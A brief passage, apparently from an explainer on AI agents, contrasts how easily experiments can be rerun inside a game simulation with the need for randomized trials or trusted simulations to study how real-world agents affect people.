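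Such experiments are unusually easy in a game, because the simulation is the world the agent acts in. Developers can't rewind the world for an agent that controls a robot or talks to customers. They can rerun its network on a stored input, but to learn how its actions affect people, they need a randomized trial or a simulation they have reason to trust.
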